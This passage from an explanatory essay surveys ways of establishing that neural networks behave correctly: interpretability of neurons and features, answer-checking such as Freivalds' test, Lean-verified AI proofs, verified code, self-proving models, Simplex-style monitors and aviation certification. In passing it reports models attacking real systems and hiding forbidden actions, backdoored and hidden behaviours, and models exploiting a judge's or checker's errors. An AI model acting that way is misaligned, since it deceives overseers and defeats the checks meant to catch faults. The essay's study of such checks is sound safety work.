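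Replacement networks have this problem in practice. Paulo and Belrose, whom Ladner and Althoff cite, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. A feature may therefore depend on the random seed as well as on the model. Méloux and colleagues call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence could ever determine a single answer. They consider it critical to understanding why the field produces so many false discoveries.

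Training a model to be readable can leave less room for rival explanations. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues reported interpretable circuits in transformers trained with sparse weights, so that most connections are absent. Ladner and Althoff say that this kind of direct circuit tracing doesn't yet scale to the largest language models. Sparse weights should also help with proofs. If each matrix multiplication in Gross and colleagues' networks added up four products instead of 32, the worst-case allowance after three multiplications would be about eight times too large instead of about 180.

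### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers turned to replacement networks because single neurons seemed unreadable, but in 2026 several groups questioned that premise. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) reported that they could describe a model's activity as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and they traced circuits through the neurons themselves. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

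Cammarata had helped establish the older view. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

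Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more precise measurements for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons. Given these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text.

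That accuracy is impressive, but it would not be enough to predict rare behaviour. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the description wrongly predicts firing in 5% of the others, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real case.

Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still serve different purposes at different times. For example, one in a Llama model adds "John" for both the Gospel writer and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

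If neurons are readable, researchers can study the model itself instead of a replacement network that may be unfaithful. Ladner and Althoff's gap would then disappear, but the labels would still be approximate and a model would still have a great many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token to keep the loss within 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If nobody understood 2–4% of the neurons needed in the largest model, there would be roughly 6,000 to 11,000 such neurons on every token.

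The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people took up interpretability research partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that looks simple on a sample of ordinary text might behave differently in those situations.

Other researchers had stronger doubts, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure conflicts less with Cammarata's 90% than it appears to, because labeling each neuron falls far short of explaining what the neurons compute together.

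### Full understanding or useful tools

Cammarata's essay revived the hope of understanding whole models just as two large teams were moving away from that goal. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced its shift to a more pragmatic approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now favours research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

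Lindsey gives two practical reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Investigators also need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Partial tools can help with safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In other models, neurons helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

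Nanda doubts that interpretability, or any other current line of research, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent AI. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes him as optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Nanda still thinks its value for earlier systems would justify the investment. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss. They list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

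Nanda's distinction resembles the difference between finding a counterexample and failing to find one. If an auditor finds neurons or features that suggest a hidden behaviour, they can often confirm it by triggering the behaviour, whether or not the interpretation was exact. If they find none, they have no comparable way to confirm that the model has no hidden behaviour. That would require an interpretation that provably leaves nothing out, and the best proofs so far retain two or three of 20 features in one layer of GPT-2.

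## Practice: checking outputs and certifying networks

None of the methods so far can show that a large network is right on every input. But someone who needs only one correct answer doesn't have to verify the network if they can check the answer independently. This is worthwhile only if checking takes less work than finding the answer. Ordinary code can check the sums of a network trained to add, but it does so by adding, so nobody would need the network.

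### A test that catches any wrong answer

Suppose someone gives an untrusted program two matrices of whole numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. The program returns a third matrix, C, and claims that AB = C. The schoolbook method of calculating AB takes n³ multiplications, because each of its n² entries is a sum of n products. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check C. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones, then calculate

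A(Br) and Cr

and accept C if the two results are equal. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications, so one round takes about 3n².

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d·rⱼ plus a total that depends only on the other coin tosses. Whatever that total is, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the entry by d, so at least one of the two values of rⱼ makes the entry nonzero and exposes the error. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most ½, and k rounds with fresh coin tosses with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

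When n is 1,000, the full calculation takes a billion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test take about 60 million and miss a wrong answer less than one time in a million. Spot checks would do far worse. With the multiplications needed for one round, a tester could recalculate 3,000 of the million entries, which would find a single wrong entry only 0.3% of the time.

The bound holds for every wrong C, even one that an attacker designed, as long as the attacker cannot predict the coin tosses. A random test of a network is useful only if later inputs resemble the tested ones. Freivalds' test needs no such assumption, because the checker supplies the randomness and the conclusion concerns only the answer at hand. (If the entries are rounded decimals, the checker has to tolerate small differences, and errors below that size get through.)

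### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs can also be very hard to find but easy to check. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in enough detail for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. An AI system can use any method to search for a proof, because the kernel will reject a faulty one.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 of them working at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, sending 2.7 million messages in the process. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and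 verify it. Because of this verification, readers can accept the theorem without reading the messages or trusting the agents.

People still have to read what the theorem states. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which contains the Lean files, the result is that in ordinary three-dimensional space, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. This is one of the alternatives in the official description of the prize problem. The result doesn't settle what happens without an external force, which someone who saw only the headline could easily miss.

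The definitions need the same care. For example, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a separate encoding of the official problem, uses a one-sided derivative to define the rate of change at time zero, because there is no earlier time to compare with.

An older encoding had a flawed final statement. In the Lean community (2025) chat, Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, pointed out that it said a smooth solution either exists or breaks down for a "problem" that already included the starting conditions. For any one choice of starting conditions, that is close to being true by logic alone, whereas the real question concerns all of them. In January 2026, members of the Lean community (2026) discussed someone's claim to have proved a result using this encoding, and one of them thought the formal statement was still wrong. The kernel can't detect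 this kind of mistake because it only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended question.

A Lean proof also covers only its own theorem. In December 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one such space, while the accompanying papers make broader claims, including that infinitely many exist. The papers also reach the result by two routes, only one of which has a Lean proof. The other uses mathematics that Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison jokes that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense"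 and invites readers to use their AIs to write one.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, shows how far people can now rely on the checker. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of code, with no explanatory paper. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also vouched for the formal statement. A computer can check 17 million lines that nobody could read in a day, and the statement itself is short.

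A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. In August 2026, Alpöge announced an AI-written proof about the six-dimensional sphere, and someone else formally proved a version of the statement. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, quoted by Kakaes in *Transformation*, said that the formal proof was making mathematicians confident in the statement, but that the effort to digest Alpöge's argument and relate it to the formal proof had "just begun".

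### Programs delivered with proofs

Lean began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). AI systems can now write a program along with a proof that it meets its specification. *VeriContest* (2026) tests the separate parts of this task on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. The table gives the best results in May 2026.

| Task | Success rate |
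|---|---|
| Write a program from a description in English | 97.51% |
| Write a formal specification from the description | 57.16% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.82% |
| Do all three from the description alone | 6.76% |

Five months later, in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The agents could change the proofs but not the theorems, and could submit up to 40 attempts, whereas the May figures are for a single attempt. The switch to Lean probably explains little of the improvement, because with the benchmark's original tools Opus 5.5 failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs.

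These proofs are about the Lean translations, so someone also has to show that the translations match the originals. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on a total of 19,555 test cases and found no disagreement with the Rust versions. Tests could validate 658 of the translated specifications. AI agents reviewed most of the others, but they looked at only a sample of 40 from 178 of them. The reviews found no errors. The link between a proved theorem and the program that runs still depends partly on testing and review, the sort of evidence that the proof was meant to replace.

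The specification can also leave out something the user needs. *AxDafny* (2026) presents a system that writes programs in Dafny. The system produced verified solutions for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, but only six of these solutions passed the contest's original tests. Of the rest, 44 took too long and two used too much memory.

Some "verified" programs have almost no specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on a standard set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their output. Dafny had proved, for example, that these programs always stop, but not that their answers are right.

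A program may be wrong even if it has a condition to meet. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 meets it, and a checker will accept the proof. Their own system requires every program to have a condition that refers to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. The system solved 7.79% of the VeriContest problems from LeetCode, a programming website, when it had to do the whole job. That run used Claude Opus 4.7, and the May results predate Opus 5.5, so current models may well do better.

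### Networks that prove their own answers

A network can also learn to supply the evidence for its own answers. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call such a network *self-proving*. It receives an input x and gives an answer y. A checker, which people have written and proved reliable, then asks the network a series of questions and either accepts or rejects y. The checker must meet two conditions:

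- For every x, some prover can convince it of the right answer.
- For every x and every wrong y, no prover can convince it with probability greater than a small number s.

The second condition covers provers that have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the checker works, so it would hold even for a network with one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser helped to design. Someone with the backdoor's key could make the network give wrong answers, but the checker would accept a wrong answer with probability at most s.

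If a network gets the checker to accept its answer on a share β of inputs, it is right on at least a share β − s of all inputs. This average depends on the distribution of inputs, but the protection against accepting a wrong answer holds for any distribution.

In their experiment, a transformer with 6.7 million parameters had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21. To prove it, the network also gives two whole numbers, here −3 and 7, for which

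−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21

The checker confirms this equation and that 21 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so 21 is the greatest. A wrong answer can never pass both checks, so s is zero here.

A network trained only to output greatest common divisors was right 99.8% of the time but proved none of its answers. After training on examples of accepted proofs, a network was right 98.8% of the time and proved 60.3% of its answers. When the examples also included the intermediate steps of the calculation, it was right 98.6% of the time and proved 96.7%. This last network fails to give a proof for 3.3% of inputs, but the user knows which ones, whereas the first network gives a wrong answer 0.2% of the time without warning. For high-risk uses, failures the user can see are usually preferable, even if there are more of them. The task is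 only a demonstration, since a classic algorithm already finds greatest common divisors quickly and with a proof of correctness.

Amit and colleagues also describe a training method that needs no recorded proofs. The network submits attempts to the checker, and training reinforces those the checker accepts. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now common in training language models, as an implementation of this idea. The reward is only as reliable as the checker. If the checker accepts any non-negative number as the largest in a list, training can reinforce programs that return 0.

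### Replacing the network with a program

If a network has learned a rule that people can express as a program, engineers can extract the program, prove it correct and run it instead of the network. Max Tegmark's example of the adder that became Python code worked this way. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested an automated method on 62 simple tasks that recurrent networks can learn. The method tries to describe the network's hidden values with a few bits or whole numbers, then searches for short formulas that calculate each new value from the old ones. It produced programs that solved 32 of the tasks.

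Papazov and colleagues went further in one respect by proving that the rule tables they extracted from trained networks correctly add numbers of any length. But people already knew how to program addition. Extraction would be most valuable for tasks that people can specify but don't know how to program, and so far researchers have mostly extracted familiar algorithms from small networks.

Someone who keeps using the network would also have to prove that it always agrees with the program, which again requires a verifier. No comparably short program is known for recognising pedestrians, so there may be no such program to extract from a network that recognises them.

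### Handing control to something simpler

A network that steers a vehicle has to act within a fraction of a second, and its commands don't come with proofs. Engineers can add two simpler components, a backup controller that they have proved safe and a monitor that determines when the backup must take over. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s for complex control software in general.

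A network drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A car with speed v and braking power b stops within v²/(2b), which is 40 metres here. The monitor makes a decision every tenth of a second, and in that time the network could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. At worst, the car would travel 2.01 metres, reach 20.2 metres per second and need another 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore lets the network drive only if the wall is more than 42.8 metres away.

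The proof is by induction. At the start, the backup can stop the car in time. The monitor gives the network another tenth of a second only if the backup can still stop the car afterwards, whatever the network does. Otherwise the backup brakes at once. The car therefore never hits the wall, and the proof uses nothing about the network except the limit on acceleration.

The guarantee depends on several facts about the car, including how hard it can brake. If rain reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises from 42.8 to about 70 metres. Engineers who want the guarantee to hold in the rain must either measure the condition of the road or let the monitor intervene at 70 metres even on dry roads. A more cautious monitor gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the network in control less of the time.

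The monitor also needs the wall's location. If this comes from another neural network that interprets a camera image, the proof depends on an unverified network. Radar or other independent sensors can help. The design also needs a backup that is always safe, such as stopping, which a car can usually do but an aircraft in flight cannot.

### What aviation asks for

Aviation regulators have long had to approve software whose required failure rate is, as Butler and Finelli showed, too low to measure by testing. They therefore judge software largely by how engineers developed it. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers are expected to trace code to written requirements and test it against them. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise the code's structure thoroughly. A supplement allows formal proof to replace some of the tests.

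These methods fit neural networks badly. The code that runs a network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a handful of inputs can exercise nearly all of it. Almost everything that matters is in the weights, and no weight's value can be traced to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (April 2021), analyzes how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI.

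The committee then drafted a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on the draft in August 2025. Its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) titles the draft a "Process Standard" for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the same month, set June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's list of documents, gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

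Regulators also emphasise process and testing. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which asks developers for "learning assurance". They must define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, keep the test data separate, and provide evidence that the network generalises and stays stable when its inputs change slightly. EASA considers formal methods a promising way to supply some of this evidence, but does not generally require a complete proof of the network.

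The FAA's July 2024 roadmap separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. It favours gradual adoption, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. It does not require proofs about networks.

This approach is understandable because verifiers can handle the small ACAS Xu networks but not most networks that interpret camera images. A record of careful development can expose gaps in the data or a reused test set, either of which would weaken the evidence from testing. But following the process doesn't establish that a network meets its specification. For the most critical functions, it is easier to justify having a simpler system that can take over than trusting the network alone.

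### Answers without a checker

Most tasks people give language models have no exact specification and no program that can check the output. If a model summarises a contract, a program can confirm that every passage it quotes appears in the contract, but no program can confirm that the summary includes everything important, because what is important depends on what the reader intends to do.

Developers often ask another language model to judge such answers. This can catch many mistakes, but the judge is also an unverified network with its own counterexamples. Amit and colleagues distinguish their work from such schemes because their checker is an algorithm that people wrote and analysed. The difference matters most in training. A model that learns to satisfy a judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors, whereas a program could hardly learn to pass Freivalds' test without multiplying correctly.

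Users can sometimes change the question so that a computer can check the answer. Someone who asks whether two programs always give the same output could require either a proof that they do or an input on which they differ. In medical advice or a historical essay, a user can check individual facts and calculations this way but has to judge the rest without a proof.
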